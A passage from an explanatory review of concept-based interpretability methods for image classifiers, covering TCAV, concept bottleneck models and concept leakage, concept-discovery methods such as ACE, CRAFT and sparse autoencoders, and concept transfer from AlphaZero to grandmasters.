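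Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. Aneurysms had a fairly high TCAV score for grade 1, although doctors associate them with a higher grade. The model did often rate grade 1 eyes as grade 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give aneurysms less weight. TCAV can reveal this problem, but it doesn't give her a concept value to change, as a bottleneck model would.

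Atienza, Bresson and colleagues add in *Cutting the Black Box* that a concept activation vector may show that a concept is necessary for a class but not that it is sufficient. Even "necessary" is too strong, because a positive derivative means only that slightly less of the concept would lower the zebra score a little. The network might still answer "zebra" with no stripes at all. A good classifier also doesn't guarantee that the vector stands for the concept, since probes trained without any examples of horses could still detect horses fairly well.

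### Who chooses the concepts

For the knee X-rays, the concepts come from an expert checklist. Radiologists use signs such as bone spurs to assign the grade, so the signs are almost certainly relevant. However, Koh and colleagues dropped 8 of the 18 signs in the data, including cysts, because at least 95% of the X-rays did not show them, which left the model too few examples to learn from. A patient whose knee is unusual because of a cyst will therefore get an explanation that can't include it. Radiologists had also checked for most signs only in patients who had at least grade 2 arthritis in one knee at some point, and the researchers counted those signs as absent in everyone else.

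The original bird dataset has 312 attributes, and for each photograph a single crowdworker with no special knowledge of birds judged which were present. Some workers called a belly red where others called it rufous, a reddish brown, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If workers had marked more than half of the crows as having black wings, they labeled every crow that way. They then kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species shared. These choices suit the training procedure, but they remove rare markings that an expert might use to tell two similar species apart.

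In TCAV, the analyst defines a concept by choosing examples, so she doesn't need a label for every training image or expertise in machine learning. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures from a search engine to show that arms mattered to a network's recognition of dumbbells. But examples also share properties the analyst didn't have in mind. When the researchers ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the example photographs showed suits. Choosing different examples can therefore change the explanation.

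A fourth option is to describe the concept in words and let another model connect the words to images. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) lists the need for concept labels as one of the main limitations of bottleneck models, and describes how developers avoid it with CLIP, a model that represents both text and images as vectors. Atienza and colleagues do this with a dictionary of concepts chosen in advance. They leave out the names of the classes so that the concept "zebra" can't be used to explain the class "zebra". An image's score for a concept depends on how well its vector matches the vector for the word. They rescale the scores to add up to 1, so if an object becomes redder, its scores for other concepts have to fall. The scores therefore do not meet the formal definition of alignment.

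### Concepts from language models

Large language models can now cheaply propose a list of concepts and fill in the labels, but recent tests give reasons for caution. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), researchers asked ChatGPT to label each species in the bird dataset using the dataset's attributes. Its labels agreed with the human ones only 21.8% of the time. A bottleneck model trained on them identified 68.5% of birds correctly, a drop of 5.8% compared with one trained on the human labels.

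The first figure probably counts only attributes that someone marked as present. Absent attributes are about nine times as common, so a program that always answered "absent" would agree with people around 90% of the time. The paper also treats the human labels as an expert standard, although they came from crowdworkers. Some of the disagreements may be the crowdworkers' mistakes. Accuracy fell less than one would expect if nearly four fifths of the labels were wrong.

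Labelling single photographs seems to work better than labelling whole species from memory. De Santis and colleagues had a multimodal language model, which accepts images and text, check 7,325 images for 293 of the bird attributes. It matched the human labels 74.00% of the time when given one image at a time, and 69.46% when given several in a grid. They warn that the human labels are too noisy for these figures to measure the absolute quality of the model's annotations. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that existing methods treat labels from language models as certain, even though the models sometimes make things up. They propose estimating the uncertainty of each label and using it in training.

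These studies test the labels more than the choice of concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) gives some indirect evidence about the choice in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. He points out that bottleneck models built without human labels still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks, and infers that the bottleneck models' concept lists leave out information in the images. Such lists also require concepts that can be put into words and a model that can interpret them, which may rule out specialised fields.

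A multimodal model can also classify an image itself and list the concepts it relied on. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, asked four such models to explain their classifications in increasingly formal ways: a plain sentence, a list of visible features, if-then rules, and axioms in a formal logic. Accuracy fell from 93.8% with no explanation to 90.1% with axioms. Unlike a bottleneck model, a model used this way can give an answer that doesn't depend on the concepts it lists, so the list may be a plausible story produced alongside the answer.

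### How a score of 0.73 can carry extra information

Most bottleneck models use soft concept scores, which can take any value between 0 and 1, while a hard score is either 0 or 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces concept leakage to soft scores. A soft score can also carry information about something other than its concept, though a dermatologist who sees a score of 0.73 for "clustered brown dots" will naturally read it as a 73% probability that the lesion has them.

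Suppose, for the sake of the example, that a lesion is melanoma only if it has both clustered brown dots and an irregular pigment network. A jointly trained model has a score for each of the two concepts, and training happens to produce these scores for the dots:

| Dots? | Pigment network? | Correct output | Soft score for dots | Hard score for dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | benign | 0.04 | 0 |
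| no | yes | benign | 0.27 | 0 |
| yes | no | benign | 0.73 | 1 |
| yes | yes | melanoma | 0.96 | 1 |

If scores above 0.5 count as "present", the soft score for dots matches the label for every lesion. But the score is 0.73 for lesions with dots and no pigment network, and 0.96 for lesions with both. The function f can therefore ignore the pigment network score and still be right every time by outputting "melanoma" whenever the score for dots is above 0.85.

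Training does little to prevent this. With a common measure of error, a score of 0.73 for a concept that is present gives an error of −ln 0.73 = 0.31. Koh and colleagues multiplied concept errors by a λ of 0.01 for birds, which reduces this one to 0.003, so a small improvement in the output is enough to offset it.

Now the dermatologist looks at a lesion with a score of 0.73, sees that the dots are clearly there, and corrects the score to 1. Since 1 is above 0.85, the output switches from "benign" to "melanoma". Her correction was accurate and the lesion still has no pigment network, but the model is now wrong. The explanation had also misled her, because the score was below 0.85 due to the missing network, not doubt about the dots. With hard scores, f would have received a 1 in both of the last two rows, and could have separated them only by using the pigment network score.

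Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, produced the same effect in trained models. Their task had two concepts, and the correct output was 1 if at least one was present. With hard concepts, the scores for the first concept were close to 0 or 1, apart from a few uncertain cases. With soft concepts and a λ of 1, the scores for the first concept also varied with the second concept and the output, although concept accuracy was essentially the same. With a λ of 0.01, the distribution of these scores looked more like the output's than the first concept's.

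### The experiments that exposed leakage

Margeloiu and colleagues tested the knee models for leakage by training them with only one of the ten concepts and comparing them with a predictor that received the true value of that concept. If the output depended only on the concept, no model should do much better than this predictor. For one concept, the predictor's error was 0.80, and the independent and sequential models had errors of 0.79 and 0.75. The joint model's error was 0.44, almost as low as its error with all ten concepts (0.42). Its single concept score must have contained a good deal of other information about the knee.

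Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps for the bird concepts. For both joint and independent models, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the one for "leg colour" did not highlight the legs. They acknowledge that existing saliency methods may be unsuited to this. The labels may also be partly responsible, because all birds of a species have the same labels, so a network can get the leg colour right by recognising the species from its head.

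The problem also occurs without joint training. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a sequential model to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. Its two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", but the images included no fours or fives. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, so guessing from the true concept labels would give 50% accuracy, but the model reached 69%.

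The soft scores leaked information even though g had never been trained on the odd-or-even task. The score for "four" depends on how far an image is from the boundary between "four" and "not four", and some digits look more like a four than others. The scores therefore preserved some of the variation among the digits, and f learned to use it. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless concepts, defined at random, leak in this way, and that a larger number of them leaks more information. So a developer can't conclude that a concept is related to the output just because its score helps predict the output.

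### Measuring leakage

Test-time correction offers one measure. If accuracy falls when a user replaces predicted concepts with the truth, the model must have relied on something else in the scores. Parisini and colleagues point out that the reverse doesn't hold, since a model may improve with corrections and still leak. They propose a concepts-task leakage score, which for one concept is

CTL = I(ĉ, y)/H(y) − I(c, y)/H(y),

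or zero if the difference is negative. H(y) is the uncertainty about the correct output y, and I is the amount by which knowing the predicted concept ĉ or the true concept c reduces it. If the four kinds of lesion in the table are equally common, knowing whether a lesion has dots removes 38% of the uncertainty about melanoma. The leaky soft score removes all of it, so the CTL is 0.62. A second score measures, in a similar way, how much extra information concepts contain about each other.

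Ordinary accuracy can miss severe leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple shapes, one with a λ of 0.1 and the other with 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every output correctly. When the researchers supplied the true concepts, the first model lost no accuracy, but the second was 67 percentage points less accurate than a predictor trained on true concepts. The CTL distinguished the two models. Across eight datasets, its correlation with this kind of accuracy loss ranged from 0.84 for simple shapes to 0.49 for skin lesions, so for skin lesions it is only a rough guide to how a model will respond to corrections.

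Researchers have since adopted the score more widely, including in *CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for bottleneck models. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.05 for an ordinary bottleneck model and about 0.10 for two designs that represent each concept with more than a single number. A fourth design scored only 0.002, but it predicts the output from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts don't have to carry extra information. A low score is therefore not evidence that the concepts explain the output. The comparison also uses only one training run per design.

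*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests whether models rely on the meaning of their concepts by shuffling the concept labels before training. A model that does rely on it should then do no better than chance. A model with hard concepts and the paper's own design both stayed at or near chance. A "label-free" model, which is trained without human concept labels, remained almost as accurate as with the true labels. Its accuracy also fell sharply when it was given the true values of all concepts. If this holds for other label-free models, their explanations may attach sensible words to scores that help prediction for reasons unrelated to what the words mean.

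### Remedies and their cost

The simplest remedy is to raise λ. Parisini and colleagues found that this reduces leakage but never eliminates it, and that above a λ of about 10 models often fail to learn the task properly. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only way to get concepts that work as intended. Independent training with hard scores prevents the kind of leakage in the melanoma example.

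This lowers accuracy, as the bird models showed. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) attributes the loss to g and f being unable to adapt to each other during training. Later methods try to recover some of it by letting hard concepts depend on one another, so that detecting webbed feet can make the model more likely to predict a flat bill. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a different kind of training, in which the model must also predict each internal representation from its concept alone. This leaves little room for other information in the representation.

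Researchers disagree somewhat about whether hard concepts solve the problem. Parisini and colleagues say that a model with hard concepts has no leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts can capture a surprising amount about an image, much as twenty yes-or-no questions can single out one object among a million. Both can be right, because Parisini and colleagues consider only whether a score contains more information than its label. Hard scores also don't correct a wrong name. The "waterbird" variable that responds to water is misnamed even though its score is already either 0 or 1.

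Another remedy is to add an extra activation with no concept label, meant to capture whatever the named concepts leave out. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with three independent concepts and an output that was positive if at least two of them were present. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. With true labels for only two of the concepts, the AUC can't exceed 0.875, because when exactly one of the two is present, the output depends on the third. A jointly trained model with scores for just those two concepts reached 0.999, so the scores must also have contained information about the third. When the researchers added an unlabeled activation for the missing concept, it did not reliably represent that concept, and it sometimes contained information about the two named ones.

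Koh and colleagues foresaw that any route around the bottleneck could also make a user's corrections less effective. If a user corrects "bone spur" but the unnamed channel also carries information about bone spurs, the output may hardly change. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried a method that makes the concept scores uncorrelated, but they could still predict each concept from the activations assigned to the others.

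### When the list is incomplete

A list of concepts is complete if the image gives no further information about the correct output once the concepts are known. The knee checklist comes close because radiologists use its signs to define the grade. Most tasks have no such definition. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments from a biopsy, using concepts such as the grade of the tumour. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list. If the image contains any hint of spread, joint training will tend to encode it in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade will then also change the model's information about spread.

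Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage is often worth having in such cases. An independent model with only 22 of the bird concepts identified 47.6% of birds correctly, while a model that also had 500 unnamed activations identified 73.3%. Earlier models of this kind responded poorly to corrections, so he trained this one to also be accurate when given the true concept values. Correcting its concepts therefore improved its output, and its concept predictions were about as good as the independent model's.

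He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The extra information must make up for what the list leaves out, and it must be separate from the part of the representation that a user changes when she corrects a concept. The melanoma example violates the second condition because one number represents both the dots and the pigment network.

Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models to see whether the unnamed activations had displaced the concepts. On average, the models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two independent models with different random starting points (4.5). Without the special training, they shared only 2.0. The overlap with the special training shows that the named concepts still matter, but 500 small weights can add up to a large effect. On at least a quarter of the photographs, the model with unnamed activations was right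 and the independent one was wrong, and the named concepts probably don't fully explain those predictions.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts, whether it leaks or not. That is true when explaining why the bird is a crow, but less convincing when explaining why the model's output was "crow", since the output of a model with hard concepts depends only on those concepts. The choice is between a complete account of a less accurate model and a partial account of a more accurate one. For someone who only wants the right species, the more accurate model is clearly better. A doctor deciding whether to overrule the model may prefer the complete account, or at least needs to know that the list is partial.

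Leakage can also help a developer improve the list. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest comparing soft and hard scores for the same concepts. If the output is much more accurate with soft scores, the list probably lacks something that matters. Experts can then look for a new concept or split an existing one into more useful parts.

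## Methods that find concepts inside a trained model

A developer can infer from a gap between soft and hard scores that her list of concepts is incomplete, but not which concept to add. She can instead search a trained network for variables that formed during training. A program sorts or decomposes the network's internal activations, then a person or a language model looks at examples of each result and names it. This requires no concept labels in advance and can find variables that nobody would have listed. However, the program optimizes a mathematical quantity, such as the distance between activations, so the results may not be familiar to anyone.

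### Grouping patches of photographs

ACE, the method of Ghorbani and colleagues, explains one class at a time, such as "police van". It has three steps:

1. A simple segmentation algorithm cuts each of 50 photographs of the class into about 15 large patches, then 50 medium ones, then 80 small ones. The three sizes are meant to capture objects, their parts and their textures.
2. The program enlarges each patch to the size of a full image, runs it through the network and records the activations at a late layer. It groups patches with similar activations and discards those that fit poorly into their group.
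3. Each remaining group counts as a concept, and its patches serve as the examples for a TCAV score, which measures its importance for the class.

The second step uses k-means clustering, which minimizes the total squared distance between the patches' activations and the centres of their groups. ACE does not use the model's output until the third step. Ghorbani and colleagues say that a person could ideally cut out the meaningful patches and group them by eye, and that ACE automates this work. People still use intuition to choose the patch sizes and layer, and to name the groups.

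Discarding poor fits makes the groups tidier but removes rare concepts. Asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van, so it forms a group, while grass that appears in only one photograph does not. Leaving out the grass is convenient when it is irrelevant, but if the model labelled that photograph because of the grass, ACE could not explain the label.

When 30 people chose between four patches of one concept and four random patches from the same class, they picked the concept as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. The researchers also scattered patches of a class's four most important concepts over a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, the network classified more than 80% of these images correctly, although there were 1,000 possible classes. A few pieces of zebra skin were enough for it to predict "zebra". For some classes, then, the arrangement of the concepts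 hardly matters, though someone who reads that the wheels and the police logo matter for "police van" will probably assume that they must be attached to a van.

### Whether the concepts are enough

Several concepts can each have a high score and still leave most of the model's behaviour unexplained. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) give an extreme example in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. Suppose a model outputs 1 if an odd number of concepts are present, and each concept is present half the time, independently of the others. Someone who knows whether each concept but one is present can still only guess the output, because the last concept determines whether the total is odd.

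They therefore measure the completeness of a whole set of concepts:

η = (A_concepts − A_guess) / (A_model − A_guess).

A_model is the accuracy of the original model, A_guess is the accuracy of random guessing, and A_concepts is the best accuracy obtainable from the concepts alone. To estimate A_concepts, the researchers represent each concept as a direction in the activations and score every patch by how closely it matches that direction, setting weak matches to zero. They train a small network to turn these scores back into activations, and the remaining layers of the original model compute the output. In the odd-number example, completeness is 0 with one concept missing and 1 with all concepts present.

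In a test on film reviews, the model correctly classified 90% of reviews as positive or negative, compared with 50% for guessing. Four concepts had a completeness of 0.97, so the accuracy from the concepts alone was about 0.5 + 0.97 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.89.

Unlike ACE, this method adjusts the concepts themselves to make them complete. It maximizes the sum of three terms:

- how well the concept scores predict the correct label;
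- how similar each concept is to the patches nearest to it;
- minus how similar different concepts are to each other.

The second and third terms stand in for human judgement, on the assumption that people find a concept easier to understand if its examples are alike and differ from those of other concepts. To check this, Yeh and colleagues made images containing up to 15 kinds of shape, only five of which affected the correct labels. Twenty people each judged two of the five methods by looking at examples of each discovered concept and choosing the shape the examples shared. With the new method, people identified all five relevant shapes, compared with an average of 3.0 for a version of ACE.

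Concepts in real data are harder to name than crosses and circles. For the film reviews, the researchers listed the words that occurred most often near each concept. One concept's list included "worst" and "awful", another's included "not", "too" and low ratings, and a third's included "excellent" and "perfectly". The remaining concept seemed to involve discussion of the plot without clear praise or criticism. Adding five phrases typical of the first concept to other reviews lowered the average score from 0.516 to 0.103, while phrases typical of the plot concept raised it to 0.594. So the plot concept affects the output, although a reader can't infer the direction from the name "plot".

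Completeness has two weaknesses as evidence that an explanation is right. First, it compares overall accuracy rather than individual answers, so a predictor based on concepts could match the model's 90% accuracy and still disagree with it on up to 20% of the reviews. Second, the small network that converts scores into activations may use the scores in ways unrelated to the concepts' names, much as a bottleneck model can use leaked information. Yeh and colleagues also note that a complete set of concepts may make no sense to people.

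### Breaking activations into parts

A patch in ACE belongs to one group only, although a photograph of someone cutting a log may show a saw, a hand and a tree trunk close together. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, allow several concepts in one patch. They take all the images that the model assigned to a class, including its mistakes, and cut out random rectangles. The activations for these crops form a table A, with one row per crop. The method then looks for two smaller tables, U and W, that minimize

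½‖A − UWᵀ‖²,

where no number in U or W may be negative. This is non-negative matrix factorization. Each column of W is a concept, and each row of U gives the amounts of the concepts in one crop.

For an invented example with three activations, let one concept be (2, 0, 1) and another (0, 1, 1). A crop with the activations (4, 3, 5) contains two units of the first and three of the second, because

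2 × (2, 0, 1) + 3 × (0, 1, 1) = (4, 3, 5).

The method never subtracts one concept from another, so a reader can think of the crop as a sum of concepts. This is the main way the method is made more intuitive.

The last layers of a classifier tend to merge everything that belongs to a class, so a concept found there may mix several things. If nobody can understand a concept, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorizes their activations from an earlier layer. A person decides when to do this, so the level of abstraction depends partly on what the reader can understand.

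To measure importance, Fel and colleagues multiply the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1 and see how much the output varies. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of this variation that remains, on average, when all the other concepts stay fixed. If the output were 3M₁ + M₂, where M₁ and M₂ are the multipliers of two concepts, the first concept would contribute nine times as much variance as the second, so the indices would be 0.9 and 0.1. Unlike the usual TCAV score, the index reflects the size of a concept's effect, and it includes effects that the concept has only in combination with others.

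In one example, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". CRAFT attributes the label mainly to two concepts, which the researchers call "dirt" and "ski pants". People who shovel snow often wear ski pants, and the network's training images probably didn't include an astronaut's trousers. This explanation is plausible, but the name "ski pants" comes from other images, and the variable evidently covers the astronaut's trousers too.

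### Sparse autoencoders

Many neurons in a network respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that involves many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to recover these directions. It represents a long list of activations using a few entries from a large dictionary, then reconstructs the original list from those entries.

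De Santis and colleagues use a standard version with two steps:

h = ReLU(W_E(a − b) + b_E) and â = W_D h + b.

Here a is the list of activations for an image, and h contains one number for each dictionary entry. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so an entry is either inactive or active to some positive degree. W_E and W_D are tables of weights, and b and b_E are constants that training also adjusts. The reconstruction is â. Training minimizes the average over all images of

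‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|hⱼ|.

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes activity in the dictionary. A higher λ gives fewer active entries per image and a less accurate reconstruction.

This formula accounts for human intuition only by favouring few active entries, since a person can look at five properties of an image but not at 2,000. It includes neither words nor the model's output. Developers also choose the size of the dictionary. Other researchers have made dictionaries up to 256 times as large as the list of activations, but De Santis and colleagues keep theirs less than four times as large because they have to pay for labelling each entry. The cost of labelling therefore partly determines how specific the concepts will be, as data on deer movement did in Rice's example.

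### Why one network can have several dictionaries

The formula for the sparse autoencoder favours splitting concepts when the dictionary has room. In an invented example, scarlet images have the activations (0.8, 0.6) and crimson images have (0.6, 0.8). A small dictionary may have room for only one entry to cover both. That entry would point halfway between them, and we could name it "red". A larger dictionary can have an entry for each. The table gives the lowest possible penalty per image when λ is 0.1 and every entry has length 1.

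| Dictionary | Reconstruction error | Penalty for activity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" | 0.0225 | 0.0940 | 0.1165 |
| "Scarlet" and "crimson" | 0.0025 | 0.0950 | 0.0975 |

Whether the autoencoder has one entry for "red" or separate entries for "scarlet" and "crimson", only one is active per image, so the split improves the reconstruction with almost no downside. This happens even if the model treats scarlet and crimson identically. Proportionality would then require the single variable "red", but the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations, not to keep only the distinctions that affect the output.

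The same formula can also merge concepts. If waterbirds and water always appear together, each with an activation of 1 in its own direction, using two entries gives a penalty of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. A single entry pointing halfway between the two directions gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, and the penalty is only about 0.14. A dictionary trained on such photographs will therefore tend to have one entry for both, and anyone who names it "waterbird" will repeat the mistake that a labelled collection would have produced.

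Matrix factorization has a similar problem, because different sets of concepts can fit the same activations equally well. Suppose two crops have the activations (2, 1) and (1, 2). One solution uses the concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1), which makes both crops mixtures. Another uses (2, 1) and (1, 2), which makes each crop a pure example of one concept. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly without negative numbers. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the factorization is generally not unique, and that the usual procedure finds only a local minimum, a solution that small changes cannot improve. A different starting point can therefore lead to different concepts.

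Researchers have found duplicates among the concepts these methods produce. Yeh and colleagues began with 70 concepts for an animal classifier and had 53 left after removing near-duplicates. De Santis and colleagues merge dictionary entries whose names have almost the same meaning. They also report that the accuracy of their final models varied by at most about 0.2 percentage points across three training runs. But the runs all used the same concept annotations, so they did not test whether a second autoencoder would produce the same concepts.

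Defenders of these methods can reply that a model may have several good descriptions. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, support this with a mathematical result that does not depend on how someone found the concepts. They prove that

incompleteness ≤ output error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

The reconstruction error is the typical distance between the original and reconstructed activations. The output error is how much the model's output typically changes as a result, and L limits how fast the output can change with the activations. Incompleteness is the error left by the best possible prediction of the output from the concepts. For example, if L is 2 and the reconstruction error is 0.05, the output error can't exceed 0.1. Two quite different dictionaries can both meet this standard, just as "red" and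 the exact shade can both accurately predict when a pigeon will peck.

This reply works for someone who wants to predict the output, but it gives no reason to believe the concepts are "the" concepts of the network. A dictionary that lists every neuron separately has no reconstruction error but explains nothing. A reader who learns that a lesion scored high because of entry 214 also needs to know whether a slightly larger dictionary would have split that entry in two. The developer can check by training several dictionaries and reporting only the concepts that recur, though this multiplies the work of naming them.

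### Naming the results and using them

In the test described earlier, just over half of the people used the most common word for an ACE concept. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues argue in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (CVPR 2025) that part of the problem is how ACE prepares its patches. Enlarging a car tyre to full image size distorts it, and filling the space around it with a plain colour can change what the network responds to. Their method, HU-MCD, uses a segmentation program called SAM to find the outlines of objects, then runs the network so that it largely ignores everything outside the outline.

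In HU-MCD, as in the earlier method MCD, a concept can be multi-dimensional, meaning that it covers several directions in the activations instead of one. The concept "wheel" can therefore cover wheels that look different from the front and from the side. The method splits the class score into a contribution from each concept and a remainder for whatever the concepts miss, so the parts always add up to the full score. For example, if a score of 10 consists of 4 from wheels, 2 from windows, 1 from a logo and 3 from the remainder, the concepts account for 70% of it.

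The researchers gave 41 people the same kind of matching and description tasks that Elisha and colleagues used for ConEx.

| Measure | HU-MCD | MCD | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70% | 31% | 43% |
| Concepts that people recognised | 67% | 50% | 46% |
| Recognised and given a description of their own | 61% | 38% | 38% |
| Similarity of different people's descriptions of one concept | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
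| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts in a class | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Even with the best method, people did not recognise a third of the concepts. MCD's results dropped the most when participants had to describe each concept differently, because MCD often produced several very similar concepts for one class. People could recognise each of these concepts but not tell them apart, as one would expect if a single concept had been split into several.

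Results for the same method also vary between studies. People correctly matched 58% of ACE's concepts in the ConEx study but only 43% here, and in each study the researchers' own method came first. Still, the older methods ranked in the same order in both studies, which gives some confidence in the comparison.

SAM's training data included outlines that people drew, so HU-MCD's concepts follow human ideas of where one object ends and another begins. This probably explains much of HU-MCD's advantage. The method can still find unexpected concepts, such as human hands in photographs of tailed frogs. But a property that isn't confined to an object, like the pink tint in the skin photographs, would be much harder for it to find.

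Fel and colleagues tested whether people can use discovered concepts to predict a model's outputs. Participants studied some images with the model's outputs and explanations, then predicted its outputs for new images. The table gives average accuracy over three sessions. The husky and wolf task used a biased classifier.

| Task | No explanation | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62% | 94% |
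| Species of leaf | 75% | 86% |
| Red fox or kit fox | 60% | 52% |

The first result is one of the clearest signs that discovered concepts can support correct inferences. On the fox task, neither CRAFT nor any other method tested helped people do better than with no explanation. Fel and colleagues had chosen this task because the model's failures were complex.

They also tested whether dividing a concept makes it easier to understand. Participants saw five image crops and had to pick the one that came from a different concept of the same class. Machine learning experts were right 70% of the time for the original concepts and 75% for sub-concepts, a difference that could be due to chance. Non-experts were right 61% and 67% of the time. When asked which group an image fitted better, both experts and non-experts chose the sub-concept about three quarters of the time. More specific concepts may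 therefore be easier to recognise, even when proportionality would favour a general one.

### Building a bottleneck from discovered concepts

De Santis and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to choose the concepts for a concept bottleneck model. They argue that a list from an expert or a language model may include concepts that don't help with the task or that no network could learn from the images. For example, language models had proposed "warm to the touch" and "medical report" as concepts for skin lesions.

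Their method, M-CBM, starts from an ordinary trained network and proceeds as follows:

1. A sparse autoencoder finds candidate concepts, and the researchers remove those that are almost never active.
2. GPT-4.1, a language model that accepts images, receives ten images that strongly activate an entry and ten that don't, and proposes a name. Half of the second group closely resemble the first, to encourage a precise description. The name may not be that of a class.
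3. GPT-4.1 marks the concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images.
4. A new layer learns to predict these annotations from the original network's activations, and a simple linear model predicts the class from the concepts.

De Santis and colleagues include the third step because they regard a name as only a hypothesis about what an entry represents. They therefore discard the autoencoder's values and train the new layer on images that match the name. If GPT-4.1 misnames an entry, the bottleneck should learn the concept that the name describes, which may differ from the one the original network used. This makes the names in the new model more reliable, but the new model does not faithfully describe the original network.

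To limit concept leakage, De Santis and colleagues control how many concepts contribute to each output. Suppose five concepts contribute 5, 3, −1.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to a class score. Ignoring signs, the first three account for 9.5 of the total of 10, so three concepts cover 95%. The researchers adjust the linear model until the average number of concepts needed to cover 95% is five. Because five is an average and further concepts can still make small contributions, Engineers Ireland's description of this as a restriction to five concepts per prediction is inexact.

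The table compares M-CBM with the original networks and with the best of the earlier bottleneck methods at this setting. The figures for skin lesions are balanced accuracy over seven classes. For everyday objects, one competing method needed too much computation to run.

| Task | Original network | M-CBM | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 75.4% | 70.1% | 64.6% |
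| 1,000 everyday classes | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

The discovered concepts clearly improve accuracy, though the original networks remain 3 to 5 points ahead. It is less clear that the concepts' names explain the improvement. When the researchers replaced the bird concepts with random words and repeated the annotation, the real concepts did better when three to five concepts made up most of an explanation. With ten or more, random words did about as well, so a long explanation from such a model may consist of sensible words whose meanings make little difference.

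The new layer also predicted its concepts better than the leading earlier method predicted its own. For birds, the average AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.62. But GPT-4.1 supplied the labels for both training and this test, so the result shows mainly that the concepts are consistent and learnable. Some concept names were probably wrong. A few concepts for ordinary moles referred to skin tone, apparently because GPT-4.1 misread highlighting the researchers had added to the images. De Santis and colleagues say there is still no systematic way to check that a model has learned the intended concepts and not something that accompanies them.

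Before building the bottleneck, a related method in *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses a language model to score each discovered concept and discard those that are hard to see, unhelpful for telling classes apart, or about the background. This may give a better new classifier, but the remaining list would be a misleading explanation of the original network whenever the background affects its output.

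### Chess ideas that grandmasters lacked

These methods assume that each concept they find has a suitable name. In chess, researchers have looked for concepts that even experts lack. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless found that one can predict many human chess concepts from the program's activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, published in PNAS, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lacked and taught them to four grandmasters.

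*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task and contains nothing irrelevant. For each concept, the researchers look for the vector v that minimizes ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, while satisfying constraints that link it to AlphaZero's planned moves. Minimizing this sum favours vectors with few non-zero entries, as the penalty in a sparse autoencoder does.

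The vectors then had to pass tests of novelty and teachability. A concept was novel if it contained information found in the activations for AlphaZero's games but not in those for human games. It was teachable if another AI program without the concept could learn it from examples and then choose better moves. The researchers presented each concept as a set of chess positions in which it mattered. Nobody named the concepts or judged whether they seemed natural.

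The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. In the first phase, each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second phase, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves and some of its calculations. In the third phase, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

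| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

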